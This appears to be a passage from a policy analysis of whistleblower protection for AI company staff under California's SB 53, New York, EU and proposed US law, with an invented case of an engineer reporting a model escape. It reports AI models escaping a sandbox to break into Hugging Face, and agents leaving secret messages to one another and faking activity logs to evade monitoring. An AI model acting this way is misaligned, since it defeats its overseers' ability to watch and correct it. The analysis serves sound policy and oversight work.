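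Because the two standards differ, an employee with a sincere but thinly supported fear may properly use the channel, yet have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identifies and punishes them. The Institute for Law & AI warns that companies can probably work out who wrote many of these reports, and that nothing in SB 53 explicitly stops them from trying. For example, if a report quotes a log that only six people could access, the company has only six people to consider.

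The channel is also slow for an emergency. A model could finish training before the first monthly update, and customers could be using it before the directors hear of the complaint. The updates may be more useful afterwards, because they give the reporter dated statements from the company that an official can compare with the company's records.

### What the company must report itself

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an authority suited to the incident, such as the police, and not necessarily to OES.

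The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count.

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the state's OES said the Hugging Face break-ins "did not meet the threshold" for a report under these rules, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives as one reason that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the statute's exclusion applies only to the deception category, and only to tests meant to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack.

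The state's view is therefore debatable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. This looks like deception aimed at the company's monitoring. A developer could argue that the behavior did not demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the category also requires.

Staff have less protection when the company's duty to report is narrow. If OpenAI had no duty to report the break-ins, an ordinary employee who told the state about them would not have been reporting a breach of SB 53. OpenAI has since asked for a wider law. It wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could defeat another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

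Other governments have set shorter deadlines. Under the deal that New York's governor and legislators reached on the state's RAISE Act in December 2025, companies must report incidents within 72 hours. City & State (2025) noted that companies there must report once they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, whereas California requires a report only when one has definitely taken place. A company in New York therefore has less excuse to wait for an internal investigation to finish.

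In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines of two to fifteen days depending on the harm, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the Hugging Face incident reportable under the Act, though future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office.

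### The case for narrow coverage, and the gaps

There is a reasonable argument for giving covered employees a right that their colleagues lack. The Institute for Law & AI criticizes the limit but accepts that people responsible for critical safety incidents are probably best placed to assess the risks, so their reports should be better informed. An agency with few specialists might also prefer risk assessments from people whose job is to make them. Everyone else can still report a breach of the law, which often requires only that they saw what happened.

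That division works badly for an escape that hurts nobody. If the company broke no law, an engineer outside the safety team who read the logs has no protected way to report the escape, even though the engineer may know more about it than the safety team does. The limit therefore keeps out some first-hand observations as well as some poorly informed opinions.

Contractors are in a worse position, since California's Labor Code protects only employees. AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses and to run safety evaluations. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts might persuade a court to treat them as employees. SB 53 does not protect staff of outside evaluation firms who make a report or help a government investigation.

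Outside evaluators can provide an account that the company did not write. Mission Local reports that the METR and Redwood Research investigators who studied the Hugging Face incident agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Evaluators who need a developer's permission to work have a reason to accept such limits and to hesitate before reporting a concern to the state.

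The thresholds have drawn criticism too. The Institute for Law & AI reads the act to mean that an employee could not report a risk of 49 deaths as a catastrophic risk. A model that threatened hundreds of people in separate accidents at different times might also fall outside the definition, because no single incident would be large enough. So might a cyberattack of any size that a person directed the model to carry out. Luskin objects to the exemption for lawful federal government activity, noting that the atomic tests in Nevada were lawful and still harmed people's health.

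The federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees, protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger". This older standard screens out trivial complaints, as a higher threshold might, but doesn't require a minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI recommended similar wording in comments on the draft of the expert study that preceded SB 53. Legislators adopted nearly the same phrase but tied it to the definition of catastrophic risk.

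A protected report may still reach someone who can do little about the danger. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OES lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, the attorney general has no clear mandate where nobody has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The attorney general may be able to do more than this suggests. Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack even though OES thought it too minor to require a report, and an investigation may turn up breaches that nobody alleged. He and OES can also pass insiders' reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to security and trade secrets.

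Expertise may be easier to acquire than a mandate. Michael Chen, who worked on *Trust but Verify* with Ziosi and colleagues, has since moved to OES. The agency's AI portal is on its cybersecurity centre's web page, and the centre's staff should be able to read network logs. Judging whether a new barrier will contain a frontier model takes different skills, and one known recruit is weak evidence that the state has them.

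### New York, the European Union and Congress

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees | A breach of the law | In force |
| California, section 1107.1 | Covered employees | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Employees, former employees and many individual contractors | A breach of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | In force |
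| EU Whistleblower Directive, through Article 87 of the AI Act | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff and others with a work connection | A breach of the AI Act | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI employees, and contractors in the 2026 amendment | A breach of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Proposed in May 2025 |

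New York's RAISE Act mainly places duties on companies. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, a law firm's guide, explains that it covers developers with revenue above $500 million that develop or operate frontier models in the state, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it closer to SB 53, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, which also lists employee protections among its contents. New York insiders already have a broad right to report under section 740, the state's general whistleblower law, which has no 50-death threshold. They must usually try to tell their employer first, with exceptions such as when they have reason to fear imminent danger to the public or the destruction of evidence.

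Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to breaches of the act. People who report a breach need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true. They may go straight to an authority, and the directive also protects some disclosures to the public, such as when there is an imminent danger to the public interest. Since November 2025, the AI Office has run an online tool through which people with a work connection to a model provider can anonymously report breaches and answer the office's questions.

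Like section 1102.5, the directive protects reports of breaches, but this is less of a weakness in Europe because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to keep the models secure. An employee in Europe who thinks a company is containing a model badly can therefore often describe the problem as a breach.

Senator Chuck Grassley's US bill would protect AI staff who report a substantial and specific danger, even if no one has broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment added contractors, but Luskin read the original bill as already covering them. Both versions were still proposals in August 2026, and any bill Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse.

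Congress could also weaken the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Section 1102.5, a general employment law, would be more likely to survive, but it could become less useful to employees because they might no longer have AI-specific violations to report under it.

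### Where the engineer could go

Section 1102.5 would protect the engineer in the invented case for reporting to any state agency, if the engineer has reasonable cause to believe that the company broke a law. The most obvious possible violation is the company's failure to report the escape, but the escape apparently harmed nobody. After OES's statement about the Hugging Face attack, the company could argue that no reasonable employee would have thought it had to report the escape. If the company discovered the escape less than 15 days ago, its report also might not be overdue yet.

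The engineer may have a stronger case under the company's published framework. If the company promised in it to stop training after an escape but kept going, it has broken SB 53. A public claim that its models had never left the closed network would also violate the law, unless whoever made it had good reason to believe it. If the logs show that the model hid its activity from the people monitoring it, the escape may count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was injured. The engineer could also cite laws against breaking into computers, but these generally require intent, and nobody at the company meant the model to get out.

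The engineer's doubts about the new barriers concern a danger and may not involve a breach. To report them under section 1107.1, the engineer must be a covered employee. Someone who maintains training systems may well be responsible for protecting the weights, and on the broad reading that would make them covered. The engineer would also need grounds for thinking that another escape could reach the threshold for a catastrophe. One harmless escape is weak evidence of that, but the evidence would be much stronger if the model had got into the controls of a power grid.

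The attorney general looks like the safest recipient, because both sections allow a report to that office and the engineer would not have to guess which one applies. The engineer could submit an account of the escape through the OES portal, but OES might not review it. The engineer could also report internally on good faith alone, but the few people with access to the logs might then come under suspicion.

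If the company offers its models in Europe, the engineer could also use the AI Office's tool. The AI Office may be better able to judge the claim about the barriers, but the directive works through the laws of EU countries, which would probably not help an employee fired in California. Section 740 would fit the engineer's concerns better than California law does, but only if the engineer worked in New York. Under Grassley's bill, the engineer could report the escape and the weak barriers together as a substantial and specific danger, without having to find a breach or estimate a death toll.

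California's rules could also affect how the engineer words the complaint. They may not protect an engineer who accurately reports a harmless escape and a doubtful barrier, so a well-advised engineer has a reason to call the escape a violation of the law or the start of a catastrophe.

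## How are people who report protected, and what does that do to the evidence?

An engineer who finds a lawful way to report a danger still risks retaliation from the company. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Of the employees who had exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Whistleblower laws are meant to reduce this risk, but they also affect who reports and what evidence those people are willing to bring.

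### From dismissal to court

Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against a covered employee for a protected report, according to the text on FindLaw. Section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law, is wider in some respects. It also protects people whose employer suspects they have reported or are about to, and relatives of people who have reported, according to FindLaw's text. The Institute for Law & AI criticizes SB 53, which added section 1107.1, for leaving out family members, because couples in the Bay Area often both work in AI. Section 1102.5 covers those relatives when the report concerns a breach of the law, but probably not when it concerns only a danger.

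Suppose the company in the invented case dismisses the engineer two weeks after the complaint and blames poor work. The engineer must first show that the complaint was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal, even if it wasn't the main one. The company must then meet a much stricter standard, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

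In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court confirmed that this test governs claims under section 1102.5. Before that, some courts had used a federal test that required the employee to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide to California employment law, concludes that the ruling makes it harder for employers to defend against such claims. The ruling can also bring out evidence, because a company that has to prove its reasons must produce the reviews, messages and access records behind them.

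A lawsuit can take years, so a covered employee can ask a court for an injunction in the meantime, such as an order to restore their job. The judge needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal, but it does not stop the company from disciplining the employee for something unrelated to the report.

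An employee who wins can recover lost pay, and the court may add attorney's fees. AI researchers often hold shares worth far more than their salaries, so damages could reach millions of dollars, which is a more serious threat to a large developer than the fine.

### A $10,000 fine

The fine for retaliation under section 1102.5 is at most $10,000 per employee for each violation. SB 497 settled that the money goes to the employee, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill (*SB 497*, 2023). A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the level at which SB 53 treats a developer as large, takes in $10,000 in under eleven minutes.

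SB 53 sets a cap of $1 million per violation when large developers break its rules on safety frameworks, public statements and incident reports. The act's penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15*, does not cover retaliation. A company can therefore be fined up to a hundred times more for hiding a reportable incident than for dismissing the employee who could reveal it. The gap would have been wider under an earlier version of the bill. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, late amendments cut the cap from $10 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

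Someone who reported only a danger may not get even the $10,000, because that fine is for violations of section 1102.5. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination* lists the laws that the state's Labor Commissioner enforces but omits section 1107.1. That may be an oversight, but a covered employee would be wise to plan on going to court.

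Retaliation complaints to the Labor Commissioner have rarely succeeded. CalMatters' *Reduce retaliation against workers* found that the office decided 9 of the 237 cases it completed in 2021 in the worker's favor, or about 4%, and dismissed the rest for lack of evidence. By April 2023, 4,878 claims were pending. The cases came from every industry, and many of the failed claims may have been weak, but these numbers would still give little reassurance to an engineer deciding whether to report.

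### Confidentiality agreements

A company can also discourage reports by contract, as OpenAI did with its exit agreements until May 2024. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to promise never to criticize the company. After press coverage, OpenAI said it would release former employees from the terms. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, gave the company credit for the change but said staff might still fear being fired and sued (The Financial Gazette, *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*).

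In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI insiders had filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, about the company's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to give up their right to federal whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures and that it had already dropped the non-disparagement terms.

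An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The agency does not have to show that the agreement silenced anyone. In one month of 2023, it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements that made staff waive whistleblower awards, and the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million over its employment and exit agreements. The insiders' claim was easier to test than most, because the SEC could demand the contracts and read them.

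In their letter to Altman that month, posted on the website of the Office of Senator Schatz, the five senators noted that OpenAI's code of conduct required its suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies and whistleblower channels, and asked whether OpenAI had them too. The company had already told reporters that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

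SB 53 now bars frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the recipients listed in the act. A promise not to talk to journalists may still bind those employees.

Section 1102.5 does not protect employees from action by an employer for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets, and a developer could call nearly everything about an unreleased model a trade secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. Section 1107.1 has no trade secret exception, which should help covered employees, but the combined effect of these laws is hard to predict without a lawyer.

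A cautious employee will therefore describe what they saw and leave the documents at work. The engineer in the invented case did this with the network logs. Someone who brings no documents may still be able to tell an official which ones to look for.

### Anonymity

A provision in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* requires staff at the state's whistleblower hotline to keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review of the call. The Institute for Law & AI says the state's external channels have no confidentiality requirement. That claim is too strong for the hotline's initial review but fair for what happens afterward.

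Callers who withhold their names avoid that risk, but their reports can be harder to investigate. *Who is a “Whistleblower”?*, a California regulator's guide, says staff may have difficulty pursuing an anonymous tip that contains too little information. The guide also says a court could order the agency to reveal an informant's identity in the public interest.

A company may work out who reported it even if officials never reveal a name. An inspector who asks for one night's logs from one training cluster reveals roughly who complained. To avoid this, the inspector could request several months of logs from every cluster, but finding the relevant entries would then take longer.

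### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-ins. Korbak was also the company's technical contact for METR's independent investigation.

The three believe that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders. Korbak wrote that the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and never put it in writing. He said that communicating with METR was his job. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations. In their open letter, Korbak and colleagues say that he removed sensitive details before sharing material and that board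 members and senior executives knew of his work. OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, that its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked, and that she accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to The Information, a technology publication that ran a story in September about OpenAI's Astra model.

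OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes a company statement calling the investigation "thorough". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports the company's claim that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three. OpenAI told Huo that they had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an internal memo, a research leader strongly agreed with the safety recommendations in the three researchers' letter and wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people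 for raising concerns. The company also said it would keep bringing in outside evaluators.

Neither side has proved its case. OpenAI has not published the violations, and may have proper reasons not to, such as staff privacy or a possible lawsuit. The researchers have not published anything from OpenAI that gives safety advocacy as the reason. METR, which knows what Korbak told it, declined to comment to Huo. The three cases may also differ. Wang and the company seem to agree that she opened the executive's email, so their dispute is about whether this was an innocent mistake.

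Records could settle much of this. Wang's request to the IT department should have created a dated ticket. Korbak's messages to METR could be compared with the policy in force when he sent them, although the three say that the company was still writing its policies during the investigation. It would also help to know whether OpenAI had dismissed other employees for similar violations. If colleagues outside safety work did the same things and kept their jobs, the researchers' account would be much more likely to be true.

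Koch and colleagues stress that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which developers promised to work with independent evaluators. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but it is weak evidence of motive because the investigation into the three may have started well before the accord. Sayidali and colleagues describe another disputed dismissal. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that her objections had nothing to do with the firing and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied.

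According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman at the end of October asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on the company's models until independent oversight existed.

### Would SB 53 cover what the three researchers did?

Sections 1107.1 and 1102.5 probably would not have protected most of the disclosures to METR. The three were likely covered employees, given their work on safety. But METR is a private organization, and section 1107.1 does not list it among the recipients of protected reports. Section 1102.5 protects people who give information to a public body conducting an investigation, and METR is not one. The law would have protected Korbak if he had given the same information to California's attorney general with reasonable cause to believe that it revealed a breach of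 the law, even if talking to investigators was part of his job.

Balesni's conversations with executives and board members come closer to being protected reports, because some of them had authority over him. He would have to show that he told them about a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53, and promoting an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning readable may not count. Opening an executive's email is not a report, so Wang would need to point to an earlier warning she gave a manager.

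If any of the three could identify such a warning and show that it contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, the misconduct it has so far described only in general terms. The three wrote their open letter after losing their jobs, so it cannot serve as the protected report.

The gap matters to any regulator who relies on outside evaluators. Staff who think they could be fired for speaking frankly to an evaluator will say less, and the evaluator's report will be more favorable or less detailed than it should be. OpenAI's remaining staff will behave much the same whether or not the company meant to discourage such conversations.

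### Stronger protection and false reports

Protection can attract people who have nothing true to report. An employee who expects to lose their job for poor work might file a complaint so that any dismissal looks like retaliation.

*Whistleblower protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants played employers who could break the rules, employees who could report them and prosecutors who decided whether to investigate. When employees could get protection just by claiming to believe that their employer had done wrong, they made more reports, both true and false. Prosecutors then became less willing to investigate, which weakened the deterrent for employers. Protection that depended on facts reduced these problems.

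California's test falls between the two because "reasonable cause to believe" requires some factual grounds but not proof. A stricter test would screen out more fabricated reports, but it would also keep an engineer who has seen one alarming log and cannot access the rest from reporting. In an emergency, that engineer may be the only person who knows about the problem. People probably lied more freely in the experiment than they would in practice, because laboratory participants do not risk their careers or their reputations among colleagues.

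### Why some inspections must happen without a report

Legal protection comes after an insider has already been punished. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) analyzes how officials can make it harder for a company to identify the person to punish. In the paper's model, an insider knows whether a company is doing wrong and sends an official a report that nobody can verify. The company cannot see the report, but it can see whether the official intervenes, and it can threaten in advance to punish the insider if the official does.

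Suppose a state inspects 90% of the companies it receives a report about, and no others. Any inspection then proves to the company that somebody reported it. If only one engineer had access to the relevant logs, the company knows who it was. The company can also threaten to punish anyone who reports, and if the threat works, it never has to carry it out. The state then receives no report, as it would if the company were safe.

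Suppose the state also inspects 30% of the companies where no insider has reported. If 100 out of 1,000 companies have an insider who reports, the state inspects 90 of those and 270 of the other 900. An inspected company then knows there is a 25% chance (90 out of 360) that its insider reported. Companies that punish the insider anyway will be wrong three times out of four and will lose loyal staff. Reporting is also less dangerous for the insider, because it raises the risk of an inspection, and the punishment that follows, from 30% to 90% instead of from zero.

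These figures are invented, but the principle is the model's main result. Officials who respond too sharply to reports will stop receiving them, so they should sometimes intervene when nobody has complained, even though this means inspecting companies that have done nothing wrong. Chassang and Padró i Miquel also show why officials should be careful about using the number of complaints to measure wrongdoing. Complaints may fall because companies behave better or because they have become better at intimidation.

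A field experiment supports the idea. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) describes a phone survey that asked workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer about harassment by their managers. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said, so that no recorded complaint could be traced with certainty to a worker's answer. The researchers knew how many false complaints they had added, so they could subtract them from the totals. With this method, reports of physical harassment rose by 290%, from 1.5% of workers, and reports of sexual harassment by 271%, from 1.8%. Building rapport with the workers first made no significant difference.

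Some differences between AI companies and that factory make random inspection easier, and others make it harder. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a state could inspect each of them at unpredictable times. But a random inspection hides the insider only if inspectors ask for the same things whether or not they have a tip. For example, they would have to request network logs routinely, so that a request for them doesn't suggest that someone has reported the company. The method also suits only measures that do little harm to an innocent company, so a state could not halt training runs at random to protect the people who report dangerous ones.

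### Do cash rewards produce false claims?

Whistleblowers can receive money under some American laws. The SEC pays between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when a tip leads to penalties above $1 million. Under the False Claims Act, a person who sues a company for cheating the federal government can keep between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. Supporters argue that employees need compensation for the careers they may lose, while critics expect large payments to attract false reports.

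*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2021) models an employee who can report real fraud or fabricate evidence of it. A court then decides whether the company is guilty, and may later try the employee for lying. The court can make mistakes in both trials. In the model, rewards work if courts are accurate enough and the state balances the size of the rewards against the penalty for lying.

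A simplified example shows why. Suppose that an honest employee would lose $1 million through retaliation, and that a true report succeeds 60% of the time. A $2 million reward is then worth $1.2 million on average, which is more than the employee would lose. Another employee, who is about to be fired, would lose nothing through retaliation and considers making up a report of fraud. If false reports succeed 10% of the time, this one is worth $200,000 on average. If courts catch half of all liars, a penalty above $400,000 would make lying lose money on average.

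If retaliation would cost the honest employee $5 million, the reward has to be much larger, say $10 million. The lie is then worth $1 million, and the penalty for lying has to exceed $2 million. If courts are less accurate and false reports succeed 40% of the time, the penalty must exceed $8 million, which few employees could pay. Such courts would probably also convict some honest reporters of lying. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that reward programs are unsuitable for countries with weak courts.

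*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) looks for false claims in lawsuits filed under the False Claims Act. Federal appeals courts had interpreted the act differently, which made suing more rewarding in some parts of the country than in others, and the paper uses these rulings to study the effect of changing the incentives. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits. The Justice Department also investigated the suits for longer and joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in a settlement. If most of the additional suits had been fabricated, those shares should have fallen.

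A settlement doesn't prove that a claim was true, since some companies pay to avoid a trial. But the earlier study by Dyck and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act often applies, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in many ways besides rewards, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the court rulings.

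On this evidence, the fear that rewards will flood agencies with made-up reports looks exaggerated for financial fraud. It is less clear that this holds for AI. A claim about billing fraud concerns past payments, so investigators can check it against invoices. They have no equivalent records for checking a claim that an AI system will escape its new barriers. A false claim of that kind is therefore more likely to go undetected, which corresponds to a less accurate court in the model.

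Whistleblowers also get a reward only if there is a fine to share. SB 53 offers no rewards, and even if California paid an employee 30% of the maximum penalty for a single violation, that would be $300,000, a small fraction of what Kokotajlo put at risk. An employee who reported a grave danger that broke no law would get nothing. Such a reward would therefore encourage insiders to report missing documents and late incident reports more than the dangers an emergency order is meant to stop. Lawmakers could avoid this by paying for information that an inspection confirms, whether or not a fine follows.

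### Punishing people who lie

SB 53 contains no penalty for a false report, but an employee who invents one has no reasonable cause to believe it, so they lose protection against dismissal. A separate California law makes it a misdemeanor to tell the attorney general that someone has committed a crime when you know they haven't. That law may not apply to false reports of SB 53 breaches, because a breach leads to a civil penalty and may not count as a crime. Anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive requires member states to punish people who knowingly report false information.

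All of these rules apply only if the person reporting knew the report was false. That is the right standard, because insiders make honest mistakes and many will have seen only part of the evidence. A rule that punished people for every report that turned out to be wrong would most affect employees who warn early, when the facts are least certain.

Even a narrow rule can discourage honest people from reporting, because they have to consider how their conduct might look after an investigation that the company helped shape. In the model by Buccirossi and colleagues, this happens if courts sometimes convict innocent people, and it gets worse as the penalty grows. An agency can reduce this effect by explaining the rule plainly on its reporting form. An engineer who mistakes an authorized test for an escape has committed no offense, but may not realize that if the form opens by mentioning prison.

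## How far should one report change a regulator's estimate of danger?

An official who reads the engineer's complaint has to consider that the engineer may be lying or may have misread the logs. Most features that make a report credible help rule out one of these possibilities but do little to rule out the other.

### What makes a report credible

First-hand access reduces the risk of mistakes. *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on how intelligence services assess human informants, treats a report as a signal that can lose information each time someone passes it on. If an engineer's account is 50% reliable and a colleague relays it with 90% reliability, an official receives a report that is only 45% reliable.

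In a large study of company hotlines, however, second-hand reports seemed more credible than first-hand ones. *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), by professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, describes more than 2 million reports made to over 1,000 listed US companies between 2004 and 2017. Managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate a second-hand report than a first-hand one. Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025), which covers the same reports, gives a larger gap, with managers nearly twice as likely to substantiate second-hand reports.

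Part of the explanation is that people report petty wrongs done to themselves but rarely those done to others. People who saw serious wrongdoing may also keep quiet because they took part in it. Managers decided which reports counted as substantiated, and in experiments described in *Not just hearsay and rumor* (Stubben, Burris and colleagues, 2024), managers suspected first-hand reporters of acting in their own interest. Some of the gap could therefore reflect managers' suspicions rather than the accuracy of the reports. Stubben and Welch did find that companies with more second-hand reports had fewer lawsuits and government fines. This suggests that the reports contained useful information, although well-run companies may just receive more of them.

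The engineer in the invented case is complaining about a danger to other people, so the usual reason to discount a first-hand report hardly applies. A second-hand report of the same escape would be weaker evidence, but it could lead the official to the person who saw the logs. The inspector general of the US intelligence agencies once used a form stating that an urgent concern could be credible only with first-hand information, and later changed the wording. Under such a rule, an official would have to ignore a report from the engineer's worried colleague, even if the engineer was too frightened to write.

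Expertise also makes mistakes less likely when it matches the claim, so the engineer's skill with network logs gives more reason to trust the account of the escape than the doubts about the new barriers. If the engineer sent a manager a warning on the night of the escape, that message would rule out both faulty memory and later invention, but the engineer could still have misread the logs.

Specific detail is easy to overrate. An Iraqi defector known as "Curveball" told German intelligence about weapons laboratories on trucks, and according to *From Unreliable Sources*, the German and American services believed him partly because his stories were so elaborate. Each added detail is one more thing that must be true, so until someone checks it, an elaborate story is less probable than a simple one. Detail is valuable because officials can check it, and the best details are those a person could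 hardly know unless the claim were true. Naming the right computing cluster proves only that the engineer works there. An outside address that the model contacted at 2:14 a.m. is a much more useful detail, because the owner of that address may have a record of the contact.

A statement against the reporter's own interest is mainly evidence that they aren't lying. If the engineer admits to having set up the barrier that failed, they risk their job and reputation, and few people would invent a story that blames themselves. They could still be mistaken about what the model did.

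A grievance, by contrast, makes a false report more likely, because an engineer whom the company has just passed over for promotion has a motive to harm it. But the same resentment may lead a person to reveal something true that they had kept quiet out of loyalty. The official should also find out whether the grievance or an internal warning came first, because the company may have caused the grievance by punishing the person for the warning. A financial stake, such as shares in a rival developer or a pending lawsuit, also gives a person a motive to lie or exaggerate. (Rewards for whistleblowers are less of a worry, because stronger incentives did not seem to bring many false fraud claims.) Neither a grievance nor a financial stake changes what is in the network logs, so a company does not answer an allegation by describing only the accuser's motives.

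### From credibility to a probability

Intelligence services have long graded informants with the Admiralty Code, which rates the source's reliability from A to F and the information's credibility from 1 to 6. Most sources reportedly receive a B2, which sounds favorable but commits the analyst to little. *From Unreliable Sources* objects that the code doesn't combine the two grades, which an analyst needs to do to judge how likely the claim is to be true.

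Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine them. In its odds form, it reads:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

The engineer's first claim is that the model got out of the closed network and reached other people's computers. Suppose, for illustration, that the official put the probability of such an escape at 2% before the complaint arrived. This prior probability corresponds to odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Suppose also that the state would receive a report like this one 30% of the time if the escape had happened, and 1% of the time if it had not. The likelihood ratio is then 30, which raises the odds to 30 to 49, a probability of 30 in 79, or about 38%.

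The same result is easier to see with whole numbers. Suppose a model escapes in 200 of 10,000 training runs, and insiders report 60 of those escapes. Of the other 9,800 runs, 1% also lead to a report, which makes 98 false reports. The state receives 158 reports, of which 60, or 38%, are true. Each safe run has only a 1% chance of producing a false report, but there are so many more safe runs that false reports outnumber true ones.

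An official can err by forgetting the prior and believing a trustworthy witness outright, as the intelligence services did with the truck laboratories. An official can also cling to the prior, as Israeli intelligence did in 1973 when it ignored human sources who warned that Egypt was planning to attack. The engineer's complaint makes an escape 19 times more probable, but that raises the probability only to 38%, so it is still more likely that no escape took place. Whether 38% is enough to justify an order depends on which order the official is considering.

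The 38% applies only to the escape. The engineer's doubts about the new barriers need a separate calculation with a much lower likelihood ratio, since a careful engineer might distrust new barriers whether or not they would hold.

### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The table keeps the chance of a true report at 30% and changes the other two numbers.

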